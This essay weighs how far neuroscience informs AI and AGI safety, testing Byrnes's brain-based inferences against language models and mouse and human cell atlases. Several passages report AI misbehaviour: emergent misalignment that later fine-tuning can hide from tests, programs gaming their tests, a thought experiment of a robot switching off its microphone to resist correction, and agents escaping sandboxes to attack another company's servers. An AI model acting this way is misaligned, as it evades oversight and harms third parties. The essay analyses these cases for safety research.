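Copying the brain in more detail does not necessarily help AI more. Henry Markram, who founded the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, said in 2009 that a detailed simulation of a human brain was possible within ten years. In 2015, his team published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, whereas a human brain has about 86 billion. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which he helped to launch, ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain. It produced useful atlases and computing tools, but no method that became important in AI.

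Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta built learning software around features of the cortex, such as having only a few cells active at a time. The software was good at spotting unusual patterns in streams of data, but it never rivaled ordinary deep learning at vision or language.

These cases don't prove that biological detail is harmful. The Human Brain Project was partly meant to serve medicine and basic science, and Numenta had far fewer people and computers than the companies that adopted deep learning. But someone who doesn't know which details matter has to copy them all or guess, and both use a lot of resources.

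The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, is the opposite case. In an operation called attention, it calculates how relevant the other words in a text are to each word and combines information from them in proportion. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) describes such networks as loosely inspired by attention in the brain. The resemblance is slight, because human attention saves effort by ignoring most of what is in front of a person, while a transformer reading 1,000 words may make up to a million comparisons in each round. In a 2024 podcast from The Transmitter, Zador called transformers almost a counterexample to the successes of brain-inspired AI.

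### The bitter lesson and the reply to it

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives the best-known argument against borrowing from minds. Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run." In his account, researchers kept trying to build human knowledge into their programs, which helped at first and then held them back. The most successful programs used general methods, mainly search and learning, that improve as computing power gets cheaper. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Speech recognition followed the same pattern, as did Go 20 years after chess.

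Sutton developed an algorithm partly by studying animals, which is consistent with his argument because the argument is about the contents of minds rather than methods of learning. He wants researchers to stop building in ideas about space, objects or multiple agents, which are close to what Spelke thinks infants are born with. He would welcome an AGI that learned its whole world model from experience.

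His argument also has little to do with where the reward comes from. A Go program that learns by playing against itself still needs a rule for who has won. If anything, his history supports Byrnes's worry that developers will leave out human social instincts, since a developer who left them out and spent the money on computing power might get ahead.

Hassabis and colleagues at DeepMind, the AI company Demis Hassabis co-founded, argue the opposite. They reason that an intelligent machine could be designed in vastly many ways, that few of these would probably work, and that the brain is the only proof that any do. They think neuroscience can suggest new algorithms and support existing ones, because an algorithm also found in the brain is probably worth more effort even if it isn't working well yet. They treat biological plausibility as a guide rather than a requirement, and they look to the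 brain for goals and algorithms, the top two of Marr's levels, not for how its tissue implements them.

This is a reasonable way to choose what to try, but the existence of one working design doesn't show that others are hard to find. People who doubt that AI needs neuroscience often say that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. Zador and colleagues answer that the pioneers of flight did study them, and that aircraft designers aren't trying to match birds, while AI researchers are trying to match people. That answer is fair, though a machine could match people at most tasks without working the way they do.

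DeepMind's history doesn't clearly support either side. Its 2013 Atari-playing program used ideas associated with dopamine and the hippocampus, and Marblestone suggests in Asterisk that this may have been the high point of optimism about learning from the brain. By 2024, the company's neuroscience team had changed its focus. Kim Stachenfeld, a DeepMind researcher, told The Transmitter (2024) that a lot of the team's good work had very little to do with neuroscience, although she thought people trained in both fields approached problems differently.

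David Sussillo has also worked on both sides, with almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs and an appointment at Stanford. In The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), he describes how the two fields have diverged. According to the article, AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and AI researchers may still learn something from neuroscience in the long term. This outlook is consistent with Sutton's view of the past decade, and it is more modest than the 2023 paper Sussillo co-wrote with Zador and colleagues, which calls neuroscience an essential driver of progress in AI.

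### How much the successes are worth

Successes are easier to remember than failures, and nobody has a list of the brain-inspired projects that researchers abandoned. Suppose 100 teams borrow an idea from the brain and 5 of them succeed, while 1,000 teams borrow nothing and 50 succeed. Borrowing made no difference, since 5 percent succeeded either way, but a historian who collected brain-inspired successes would still have five examples that seemed to show it helped.

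People also sometimes credit biology for a method that engineers had already found. DeepMind's Atari program used experience replay, which means it stored its past experiences and repeatedly trained on random samples of them. Hassabis and colleagues write that theories of how the hippocampus and cortex cooperate directly inspired this method, and they cite a well-known version of those theories from 1995. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had described experience replay in 1992. Engineers had therefore found the method without that theory, though DeepMind's researchers may have been thinking about the hippocampus when they adopted it.

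In *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (The Transmitter, October 2026), the neuroscientist Renato Duarte tries to measure neuroscience's influence on AI by tracing citations between the fields. He reports that the connection is real and growing, but narrow. Much of what AI takes from neuroscience consists of classical concepts, and he thinks the way recent AI achievements work owes "surprisingly little" to neuroscience. A reply listed on The Transmitter's *Machine learning* page objects that citations may miss ideas that people carried from one field to the other. That could be true, but a good idea from someone trained in neuroscience isn't necessarily based on how the brain works.

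The successes are also closer to one connected success than to three separate ones. Convolutional networks are made of artificial neurons, and the Atari program combined convolution with a form of temporal-difference learning.

### Suggesting a design and predicting one

In most of these cases, engineers took a design idea from biology and tried it. Bad ideas do limited harm in this process, because engineers can drop whatever doesn't work. LeCun's group didn't need to know in advance whether sharing filters was a good idea, because they could count how many digits the network classified correctly.

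Byrnes uses the brain to predict what a brain-like AGI will contain and how it could go wrong. According to Asterisk, he also expects AI researchers to converge on a brain-like design whether or not they set out to copy the brain. Safety researchers have to act on such predictions before there is a finished machine to test them on, so the record of engineers getting useful ideas from biology doesn't help much. The relevant evidence is cases where people used rough biology to correctly predict what others would build or how it would fail, and there are far fewer of those.

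Predictions about what people will build have a mixed record at best. Many inventors before the Wrights expected to fly by flapping. Zador and colleagues argued in 2023 that most of the work of building general AI could consist of matching animals' perception and movement, after which human-level intelligence would be a smaller step. AI has since become very good at mathematics and programming without first matching animals in these abilities. The route Zador and colleagues described might also have worked, but developers took another one. Mineault (2026) concluded that "we are very bad at predicting exponential technology" after looking back, in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, at essays from 2014 on the future of neuroscience, many by people who were planning its largest projects.

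Predictions about failure have gone wrong too. In 2013, researchers found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a convolutional network confidently mistake one object for another. Someone who knew that these networks resembled the visual cortex might have expected them to make roughly human mistakes.

Wilbur Wright drew a more useful lesson from birds. In *Observations on Soaring* (1900), he noted that buzzards, which hold their wings in a shallow V, had more trouble balancing in strong winds than hawks and eagles, which hold theirs level. He concluded that the V shape helps only in still air and makes side gusts much more disturbing. This also applied to gliders, because a gust pushes on a raised wing the same way whether the wing is made of feathers or cloth.

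His example suggests that we can tell a good prediction from a bad one by asking where each feature came from. Curved wings work because of how air behaves, which is the same for birds and airplanes. Birds flap because muscles pull back and forth, and because a freely spinning propeller would twist any blood vessels and nerves connected to it. A forecaster in 1890 who asked about the origin of each feature could have predicted that successful aircraft would have curved wings, and doubted that they would flap.

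The same question separates the three inferences. The need for a reward function seems to come from the task, because a learner can't improve without a standard. The value inference depends on how a learning rule divides credit between things that occur together. If an AGI uses such a rule, it faces the same problem as an animal, just as a glider faces the same gusts as a buzzard.

The world-model inference is more mixed. Any agent in a changing world has to learn from experience, but starting from almost nothing is more like a bird's flapping, which aircraft don't need. Animals start that way because they can't copy their parents' brains, while developers can copy a trained network.

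## Whether the conclusions carry over to the AI systems being built

The leading AI systems of late 2026 are language models, which Byrnes doesn't count as brain-like. So an argument from brains to AGI must also assume that the AGI will resemble the brain in whatever respect the argument relies on.

Each of the three inferences depends on a different similarity between the brain and the AGI. The reward inference requires a training signal that the AGI's own learning doesn't set. The world-model inference requires that designers can't find the AGI's concepts when they write its reward function. The value inference requires a learning process that can attach dispositions to any concept that fits the training. An AI system could resemble the brain in one of these ways and not the others. If the relevant similarity is missing, the conclusion may still be true, but the evidence for it has to come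 from studying AI systems instead of the brain.

### Rewards from raters, judges and tests

A language model starts with random weights and learns to predict the next piece of human text. Its error on each piece is −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, and after that use reinforcement learning. The RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* repeats LeCun's 2016 comparison of prediction to a cake, training on examples to the icing and reinforcement learning to the cherry on top. For agents, reinforcement learning may now take a much larger share of the computing power.

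The rewards come from three main sources. One is a reward model, a second network that learns from human judgments. Raters compare two answers to the same question, and developers train the network to give each answer a score so that:

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the network predicts that raters will choose A 73 percent of the time. If they choose B, training narrows the gap. The network can then score answers that no rater has seen, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The scoring network, called the reward model, learns what to reward from raters' choices rather than from written rules, so if raters tend to pick confident answers over correct ones, confident answers will score well.

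Another source is an AI judge. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares answers and picks the one that better follows a list of principles. People write the principles, but the judge's learned understanding of a word like "honest" determines the score.

The third source is an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. This is the closest to AlphaZero's rule for winning a game. It can still reward the wrong thing, since a program that detects the tests and returns the expected answers will also pass.

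| Source of reward | Set before the model trains on it? | What people write themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Yes, though developers may retrain it along the way | The raters' instructions and the training method |
| AI judge | Yes | The principles |
| Automatic check | Yes | The whole rule |

Something outside the model's current learning sets the standard for all three, so they are "hand-coded" in the sense that the reward inference needs. Only the automatic check is literally hand-coded, item by item.

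But reward explains less of a language model's behavior than of an animal's. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (July 2026), Byrnes gives a made-up example in which imitating text raises the chance of completing a task from 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ to 0.1 percent, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90 percent. Imitation doubles the chance about 322 times, and reinforcement learning about 10 times. One commenter objected that a few changes can matter far more than the rest, because a model's goals might take very little information to specify, while other facts, such as the name of a bakery's best-known pastry, are irrelevant to safety.

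Byrnes largely agreed, but pointed out that goals can also come from imitation. A model that has only learned to predict text may continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat. If it has tools, that prediction can become an action, even though no reward function has ranked being warm above being cold.

### Concepts learned from human text

Much of the inference about world models applies to language models, since their designers don't write or label what the models learn. But a language model forms its world model before its developers start to reward it, so by then it has already learned about honesty and Alzheimer's disease.

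Developers can therefore use a concept in a reward without finding it inside the network, by naming it for a judge model that has already learned it. A reader suggested to Byrnes that the judging part of a brain-like AGI could also be a neural network. He was open to the idea but asked how anyone would train it, and whether they would collect 5,000 examples of an AI accepting correction and 5,000 of an AI resisting it. Training on human text partly solves this problem, since a language model can tell many such cases apart without a specially collected dataset. The judge can still be wrong or easy to fool, and a model trained against it may learn to exploit its mistakes.

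Concepts that come from human text are also more likely to match human words. AlphaZero needed no human games, and a brain-like AGI that learned mostly from its own experience might form useful concepts that nobody has a name for.

Researchers can sometimes find a concept in a language model and still use it after further training. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a test on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, in which researchers extracted a direction in the network's activity that corresponded to honesty. They also trained a copy of the model on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. When they pushed the copy's activity along the original model's honesty direction, the honesty score rose to between 75 and 79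 percent, depending on the method.

The old address still worked after training that had badly changed the model's behavior, which is some evidence against Byrnes's worry that concepts will move as a model keeps learning. But one round of training is much less than months of continual learning, and at least a fifth of the answers were still misaligned.

### From insecure code to malice

The value inference predicts that training a model on a narrow task can give it a much broader disposition, if the broad one also fits the training. Jan Betley and colleagues reported a case of this, called emergent misalignment, in 2025 and then in *Nature* in 2026. They trained GPT-4o on thousands of examples of an assistant that supplied insecure code without warning the user. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*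 (2025), a survey, puts the rate of such answers at about 20 percent for GPT-4o and 50 percent for the later GPT-4.1.

The training examples were consistent with both "write insecure code" and "harm the user", much as the customer-service rewards were consistent with both "solved" and "grateful". In a control experiment, the users in the examples asked for insecure code to use in a security class. Training on those examples didn't make the model malicious, although the code was equally insecure. So the model trained on the original examples must have learned something about what the assistant was doing to the user, as well as how to write the code.

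Later studies suggest that this is a general tendency. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) lists experiments that produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. It also cites Anna Soligo and colleagues, who found that models trained on different narrow datasets shifted in nearly the same internal direction. They argue that training finds the broad solution because it is easier to learn than the narrow one. In the experiments the survey describes, adding this direction to a normal model's activity caused up to half of its answers to be misaligned, and removing it from a misaligned model eliminated the misalignment.

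Betley's models learned by copying examples, with no reward, so the experiment didn't test the premise that reward changes the value of active concepts. Other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, including in models that learned to cheat on their tasks and in one study whose rewards had no harmful content, so the conclusion of the value inference seems to hold under more than one training method. These results aren't fully independent, because all the models first learned from human text, in which people who sabotage others' work tend to be bad in other ways. A brain-like AGI with a different education might group concepts differently.

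It's also unclear how much a misaligned answer reveals about a model's goals. GPT-4o still gave ordinary answers most of the time, which could mean that it had learned to play a villain occasionally. A 2026 position paper cited in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that research describing misalignment in human terms needs stronger evidence. The most worrying later finding doesn't depend on how that question is settled. Jan Dubiński and colleagues found that common remedies, such as further training on harmless data, could hide the misalignment from general tests while leaving it intact for prompts that resembled the original training data. As with the salt-starved rats, behavior in one condition didn't reliably predict behavior in another.

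### Which route leads to AGI

Byrnes has a different reason to keep studying brains. In *My AGI safety research*, a review posted on December 4, Byrnes (2026) still holds that human intelligence comes from a large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centered on the cortex, and that this algorithm is more powerful than language models. In the 2025 version, he wrote that nobody yet knows how the algorithm works, but that someone will eventually reverse-engineer it or invent something similar, and that AGI and superintelligence will follow.

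He thinks people can figure things out, especially over long periods, in a way that language models never will. His example is a teenager who takes her first class in number theory and, many years later, understands some of the most advanced mathematics. Her later notes would make no sense to her younger self. He argues that reinforcement learning changes a language model much less than that, since its written reasoning is still mostly readable. By contrast, AlphaZero surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in 72-hour training runs.

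Language models have produced new results on well-known mathematical problems, including the unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture. Byrnes replies that a mathematician with the right background can understand such results quickly, using concepts people already had. That may be true, but as one commenter pointed out, a mathematical discovery is often one small new idea that rearranges familiar ones. By Byrnes's standard, much human research wouldn't count as figuring things out either.

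Making each step of a task more reliable can also greatly increase what an agent achieves. If a task takes 20 correct steps in a row, and reinforcement learning raises the chance of getting each one right from 10 to 95 percent, the chance of finishing rises from 1 in 10²⁰ to about 36 percent. Byrnes uses similar numbers to argue that the model needn't have learned anything fundamentally new, but that makes little difference to the people the agent affects.

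AI agents can already work together for days on things nobody asked them to do. Zador's essay *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes a July 2026 cybersecurity test at OpenAI with about 1,200 agents, each supposedly sealed in its own environment. The agents broke out and began to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on servers at another company, Hugging Face.

None of this proves that language models will become AGI. But Byrnes says he is giving his opinion without defending it, and that he finds it hard to turn into concrete predictions. He is confident that language models won't invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonize the galaxy, but that prediction is compatible with almost any lesser achievement. "Never" is too strong a word for a limit he can't describe more exactly, especially when language models keep gaining abilities. His claim that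 the cortex has a better algorithm could still be right. Developers might reach AGI with language models and then find that algorithm, perhaps with the AGI's help.

Seth Herd, another AI safety researcher, thinks the most likely route to an AI that could take control is a language model with added systems for continuous learning and executive function. Executive function is the ability to manage one's own thinking and stick to a goal. Herd accepts that the brain-like AGI Byrnes expects could overtake this route. On Herd's route, designers would have a trained world model to inspect before they chose the final reward. But once the machine learned continuously, its concepts would again move or change, which is one of the problems with brain-like AGI.

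The two routes may also be closer than Byrnes thinks. Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and AI and helped develop the *Reward Bases* model, has written that machine learning researchers have already worked out a lot about how the cortex works. If so, a language model resembles the Learning Subsystem fairly well, and the main thing it lacks is a Steering Subsystem.

### Wants that outlast training

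Chen and Macosko take roughly that view. They think the Learning Subsystem improved by getting bigger, as language models do. Developers add alignment to the models afterwards through RLHF, whereas evolution gave animals many drives that check each other. Chen and Macosko suggest that aligning AI may be hard because people are trying to do it without an equally rich objective.

A reward model can have billions of learned connections, so it may not be short on detail. A bigger difference is that it is used during training and usually plays no part once the language model is in use. The hypothalamus stays active, so a person who ignores hunger at noon will feel it again at six, whatever they have read or been told in between.

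In his essay, Zador proposes learning from how a small set of wants in the brain keeps durable control over a much larger cognitive system. In his terms, a system knows about a harm if it represents it internally, and cares if that representation affects its behavior. Before running code on Hugging Face's servers, one of OpenAI's agents wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another agent urged it to continue, and it did. Zador concludes that the agents knew they were breaking the rules and didn't care.

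By his own definition, though, some of them cared a little. A few agents walked away, and the one that objected dropped its objection only under pressure. Because their concern was weak and didn't last, durability is the most useful part of his proposal. That agent also had the concept of unauthorized harm already, in words a developer could read. No such readable concept was available when evolution connected drives to things an animal would learn later.

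*Artificial Id* (2026) describes an experiment with a very small controller that receives no reward for any particular task and is too small to reason. It is modelled on a bacterium, which moves toward food by changing how often it turns. The researchers suggest that a larger version could provide the drive for existing AI models and keep adapting after deployment. They also warn that alignment would then have to cover the whole continuing system, because its drives could persist from one task to the next. A mistake in those lasting drives would affect everything the system did, whereas a bad aim that a language model picks up in one conversation may disappear when the conversation ends.

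Copying human wants might not avoid such mistakes. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes considers using human social instincts as a starting point for an AGI's motivation, but sees several dangers. The AGI might care about the wrong group of beings, or its desires for particular outcomes might gradually crowd out its desire to behave well. Human honesty and helpfulness may also depend on a rough balance of power between people, which wouldn't exist between people and a superintelligence. Even a perfect copy of the Steering Subsystem would need its own argument from resemblance, because the drives would operate in a different situation.

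### How Hawkins reached the opposite conclusion

People can share a rough model of the brain and still disagree about whether AGI would be dangerous. Jeff Hawkins agrees with Byrnes that the cortex runs a general learning algorithm, that older parts of the brain supply the motivation, and that people can build an AGI on the same principles. But in *A Thousand Brains*, he concludes that such a machine would not threaten human survival.

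He compares the cortex to a map, which shows how to reach a place but supplies no motivation to go there. Designers would have to add the motivation themselves, and he agrees that they should, since construction robots sent to Mars would be useless if they sat idle. He expects designers to add safeguards too, like the system that brakes a car before it hits something. He argues that a machine would be dangerous only if it obeyed its first instruction and ignored all later ones, and he asks why anyone would build one like that.

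Byrnes thinks an AI could end up ignoring instructions without anyone programming it to. He uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. Its owner walks over to ask for tea instead. The robot can predict that if it listens, its goal will change to fetching tea and the coffee will never arrive. If it switches off its microphone, it will fetch the coffee. It judges both plans by its current goal, so it switches off the microphone.

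A better goal, such as fetching coffee unless told otherwise, would avoid this, but the designers still have to get that goal into the machine. The robots on Mars might need an oxygen machine, which needs a gear, which needs a lubricant. If the judging code is simple, it can't recognize a lubricant, so it has to learn to rate thoughts highly when they lead toward things it already rates highly. Its learned ratings may then drift away from what the designers wrote. A safeguard that blocks the robot from copying its own code has a similar weakness. It may work while the robot is naive, but a clever robot with the goal of copying itself will look for a way around it.

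Hawkins and Byrnes agree on most of the reward and world-model inferences. But Hawkins assumes that a machine will have the motives its designers intended and no others, while Byrnes considers this an unsolved problem. The layout of the cortex can't settle this disagreement. Hawkins's own book contains evidence against his assumption, in a section on how people can use the neocortex to thwart the old brain, which he thinks they should do more often.

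The language models of 2026 are also evidence against Hawkins's view. Betley's team trained a model to write insecure code, and it sometimes became malicious on unrelated topics. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, though OpenAI hadn't designed them to. Hawkins could reply that these systems aren't built like brains, but he would then have to explain which feature of a brain-like machine makes its motives easier to set.

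## Observations that would confirm or refute the three inferences

Hawkins and Byrnes may never settle their disagreement about the motives of future machines unless one of them names a result that would change his mind. Anyone who relies on the two-subsystem model has the same problem. Critics can fairly complain that its defenders could reclassify any awkward finding, and the best answer is to state before an experiment which results would refute the model.

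### What each inference predicts

| Inference | Prediction | What would count against it | Observed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | An animal that has learned nothing already has signals that can train it, and learning can't permanently replace them | Learning that rewrites the training signals for good, so that injury, for example, no longer teaches the animal anything | Learning can mute innate signals, as placebos do, but there is no known case of permanent replacement |
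| World-model | Nobody can tell from a cell's type and position which complex concept it will represent | A complex concept that occupies the same cells in every newborn and stays there | A few things useful to an animal's ancestors, such as faces, have roughly predictable places |
| Value | Agents sometimes pursue something that merely accompanied their reward | Agents that reliably pursue only what the reward function detects, even in new situations | Salt-starved rats gnawed a lever that wasn't salty, and models trained on insecure code became malicious |

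Chen and Macosko give two further pieces of evidence on the reward inference. The first is that stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents can produce thirst, itch, nausea or a hunger for air. The second is that caribou time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. Climate change has shifted when the plants grow, but the caribou still migrate at the same time of year. This is weaker evidence than the rodent experiments, because the timing of migration may be a fixed response rather than one learned through reward.

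### Where the neuron types are

In December 2023, several teams published atlases of the whole mouse brain that sort cells by which genes are active in them. A computer clusters cells with similar gene activity, and each cluster is a candidate cell type.

Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, profiled about 7 million cells, kept the roughly 4 million that passed quality checks, and sorted them into 5,322 clusters, 98 percent of which were neuronal. The hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain had the most clusters. The cortex and closely related areas had only an intermediate number, even though they take up 4 to 15 times as much space as the brain's other major structures and the team profiled far more cells from them.

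Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, analyzed a separate set of 4.4 million cell nuclei and found 4,998 clusters. Diversity was highest in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla of the hindbrain. The bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, one of the regions that are hard to place on Byrnes's map, was also very diverse.

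In *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) imaged about 10 million cells in place. They used Yao's clusters, so their atlas isn't an independent count of cell types, but it shows how the types are arranged. For each cell, they counted how many broader groups of neurons appeared among its 50 nearest neighbors. This number was also much higher in the midbrain, hindbrain and hypothalamus.

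Human brains show a similar pattern. The Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy* describes an atlas of more than 3 million nuclei from three donors, grouped into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters. In Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023), Kimberly Siletti, who worked on the atlas, says her team was a bit surprised to find many more types of neuron in the brainstem and hypothalamus than in the cortex. Many neuroscientists had expected the cortex to be at least as diverse as any other region. Richard Masland, an expert on the retina, estimated in 2004 that the cortex might contain 1,000 types.

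### Two scaling laws

Chen and Macosko, who were the senior researchers on Langlieb's atlas, proposed an explanation in February 2026. They compared the number of neurons in each region of the mouse brain with the number of types, using a power law:

number of types = c × (number of neurons)ᵇ

They report that b is below 1 for the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, and above 1 for the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum. As a hypothetical example, a region with ten times as many neurons would have only about 1.6 times as many types if b were 0.2, and about 16 times as many if b were 1.2.

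On this account, learning regions grow by copying the same circuit, much as engineers enlarge a neural network without changing its design, whereas steering regions grow by adding new circuits for new jobs. More copies of a general-purpose circuit wouldn't supply the rules for swallowing, for example, which requires a brainstem circuit to activate dozens of muscles in the right order while accounting for breathing and the contents of the mouth and stomach.

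This fits Byrnes's model well, but Chen and Macosko sorted the regions into two groups before comparing them, and moving a region to the other group could change both values of b. For example, they mention the thalamus among the most diverse deep regions but assign it to neither subsystem, while Yao's team found relatively few clusters in it for its size.

Researchers could avoid this problem by having a program sort brain regions without labels for which ones are supposed to learn. Quanta Magazine's *Fed on Reams of Cell Data, AI Maps New Neighborhoods* (2026) describes an algorithm that divided the mouse brain into 1,300 subregions by predicting which cell types occur together. Researchers could fit these subregions first with one power law and then with two. The scaling argument would fail if one law fitted as well as two, or if the program grouped much of the cortex with the hypothalamus.

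The number of types also depends on how a type is defined. Yao and colleagues found that clusters in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain are more alike than those in the cortex and cerebellum, and that single areas of cortex contain more clusters than many of the small nuclei deeper in the brain. They warn that some clusters may not be true types. But the atlas may also miss some types in the midbrain and hindbrain, because large neurons from these regions are especially likely to be damaged during preparation.

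They also explain the pattern differently, suggesting that the lower parts of the brain handle survival and have kept many dedicated cell types that changed little during evolution, while the upper parts expanded and diversified faster. Chen and Macosko think evolution is still adding types to the steering regions, and cite new ones in the midbrain. The University of Cambridge reports important differences from the mouse in HYPOMAP, an atlas with over 450 cell types from the human hypothalamus. That favors Chen and Macosko on this point. Neither explanation settles whether the cortex contains anything useful at birth.

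A region with many cell types can still learn, and a region with few can have innate contents in its connections. The counts are still relevant because, in the experiment with handwritten digits, the artificial genome specified each unit's connections using a label on the unit. If cortical neurons have few distinct labels, a real genome has fewer ways to specify their wiring, though it could also use a cell's position. The mouse atlases describe adults, in which some genes that guide wiring before birth may be inactive, so an atlas of the developing cortex would be a better test.

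The counts don't depend on Byrnes's model, but he inspired Chen and Macosko's interpretation of them, so that interpretation isn't independent support for the model.

### Shame from an electrode

Byrnes traces even shame and compassion to the hypothalamus and brainstem. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in a patient's brain to investigate or treat an illness, and the patient can describe what happens when the surgeons turn on the current. Chen and Macosko cite cases in which stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus apparently caused despair, shame, extreme generosity and déjà vu. Current near one part of the hypothalamus made one patient feel profoundly ashamed, sad and afraid, but not angry.

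The evidence for generosity is weaker than the rest. The cited article is a case series on reckless generosity, Parkinson's disease and dopamine. Many people with Parkinson's take drugs that affect dopamine signaling in much of the brain, so we can't tell from their behavior where generosity comes from.

Even in the other cases, the feeling may not originate at the electrode. In the patient who felt shame, pulses to the hypothalamus produced responses in the amygdala, the hippocampus and several parts of the cortex, and the feeling could have depended on any of them.

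Stimulating parts of the brain that Byrnes puts on the learning side can cause emotions too. *What's in a "smile?"* describes smiling and euphoria during stimulation near the nucleus accumbens, which is part of the striatum. Another patient had episodes of guilt when current reached the amygdala. *Brain Stimulation's Complex Emotional Effects* (Neuroskeptic, 2021) describes a woman with severe depression who had ten electrodes in different parts of the limbic system, a set of regions associated with emotion, and felt a wide variety of emotions when stimulated.

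These cases therefore can't show that drives reside only in the hypothalamus and brainstem. They do show that activity starting there can produce a complex social emotion in an adult with an intact cortex. This counts against the idea that these regions deal only with crude needs like hunger, but we would expect it whether the hypothalamus contains an innate circuit for shame or merely activates one that the cortex has learned.

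An experiment on animals could separate these possibilities better. Researchers would find a patch of cortex that an animal will press a lever to stimulate, then take a new animal and silence the steering circuits that respond to this stimulation. Byrnes's model predicts that the new animal would not learn to press the lever. If it learned anyway, the cortex could apparently supply a standard of its own. Silencing the whole brainstem would stop the animal's breathing, so the researchers and defenders of the model would have to agree beforehand on which circuits to silence. Otherwise, if the animal learned, defenders could always say that the researchers had missed a circuit.

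### How much an observation should count

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how far an observation should change someone's beliefs. Suppose the cortex starts out either blank, with no useful contents, or prepared, with many useful contents in its connections. Someone gives the blank theory a probability of 60 percent and the prepared theory 40 percent. All the probabilities in this example are illustrative.

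Both theories allow the deeper parts of the brain to manage breathing, hunger and swallowing, so suppose both give an 80 percent chance that atlases will find the most neuron types there. After the atlases come out, the probability of a blank cortex is:

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.6

The relative odds of the two theories haven't changed. They would also stay the same if both theories had given the finding a 5 percent chance, because the equal probabilities cancel. The finding could surprise everyone and still not help in choosing between these two theories.

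The atlases could count against a third theory, that the most intelligent part of the brain should have the most cell types. Any probability that theory loses goes to the other two, but the odds between them stay at 3 to 2.

Now suppose researchers search the newborn cortex for cells that represent the same complex thing in every animal. They have a 10 percent chance of finding some if the cortex is blank, perhaps by mistake, and a 50 percent chance if it is prepared. Finding them would lower the probability of a blank cortex from 60 to 23 percent:

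(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.06 / 0.26 = 0.23

Finding none would raise it to 73 percent.

The effect on a conclusion about AGI would be smaller, because developers may start a network from random weights whatever brains do. Suppose the world-model inference is 90 percent likely if the cortex is blank and 60 percent likely if it is prepared. Its probability starts at 78 percent, then falls to 67 percent if the researchers find the cells or rises to 82 percent if they don't. If the reward inference is 95 percent likely under both theories, it stays at 95 percent either way.

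### Recording from newborn cortex

When Patel asked Marblestone about claims that the cortex has a universal learning algorithm, Marblestone answered, "This is a huge question and we don't know." Researchers could answer part of it by recording from newborns to see what the cortex contains before it has learned much.

Researchers could expose young mice to things that matter to mice but that these mice have never encountered, such as the smell of a predator. Mice are born deaf, so they could not be tested with another pup's distress call until their ears open at about 12 days, and the researchers would have to keep them from hearing such calls before the test. The researchers would record from the cortex, identify each cell's type and position, use half the litters to learn which cells respond to what, and then predict the responses in the other half.

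They should also try the method on the hypothalamus, where it ought to work. If it couldn't find known cells there, its failure in the cortex would mean very little. *A spatial and projection-based transcriptomic atlas of paraventricular hypothalamic cell types* (Li, Butler and colleagues, 2026) identifies one group of cells in the hypothalamus by the activity of a gene called Brs3. These cells reduce how much mice eat, and silencing them makes mice gain weight. *Transcription factor codes patterning neuronal groundplans of the cerebrum* (2026) reports that combinations of regulatory genes also distinguish families of neurons in the fruit fly's cerebrum, a region that helps regulate motivated behaviors such as mating.

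The world-model inference would be doubtful if the predictions worked in the cortex for something as complex as another animal's distress, and if the same cells still represented that distress after months of learning. If the predictions worked only for edges or looming shapes, that would be evidence against the idea that the cortex starts out blank, but it would not refute the inference.

Byrnes might reply that the cells had learned their role from spontaneous activity before birth. But that wouldn't change the safety conclusion, because a designer could point to the concept whether or not it was learned.

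### Tracing the inputs to dopamine neurons

The reward inference requires a signal that isn't learned. If dopamine neurons help to train the brain, some such signal should reach them, and a complete wiring diagram would show the possible routes. Researchers have mapped every neuron in a fruit fly's brain, so they could start by tracing the inputs to its dopamine neurons back to their sources.

Byrnes's model predicts that some routes come from learning parts such as the mushroom body. It also predicts routes from cells that carry information about sugar, injury or the state of the body, follow the same pattern in every fly, and bypass the learning parts. If every route passed through the learning parts, that would be strong evidence against his account of where reward comes from.

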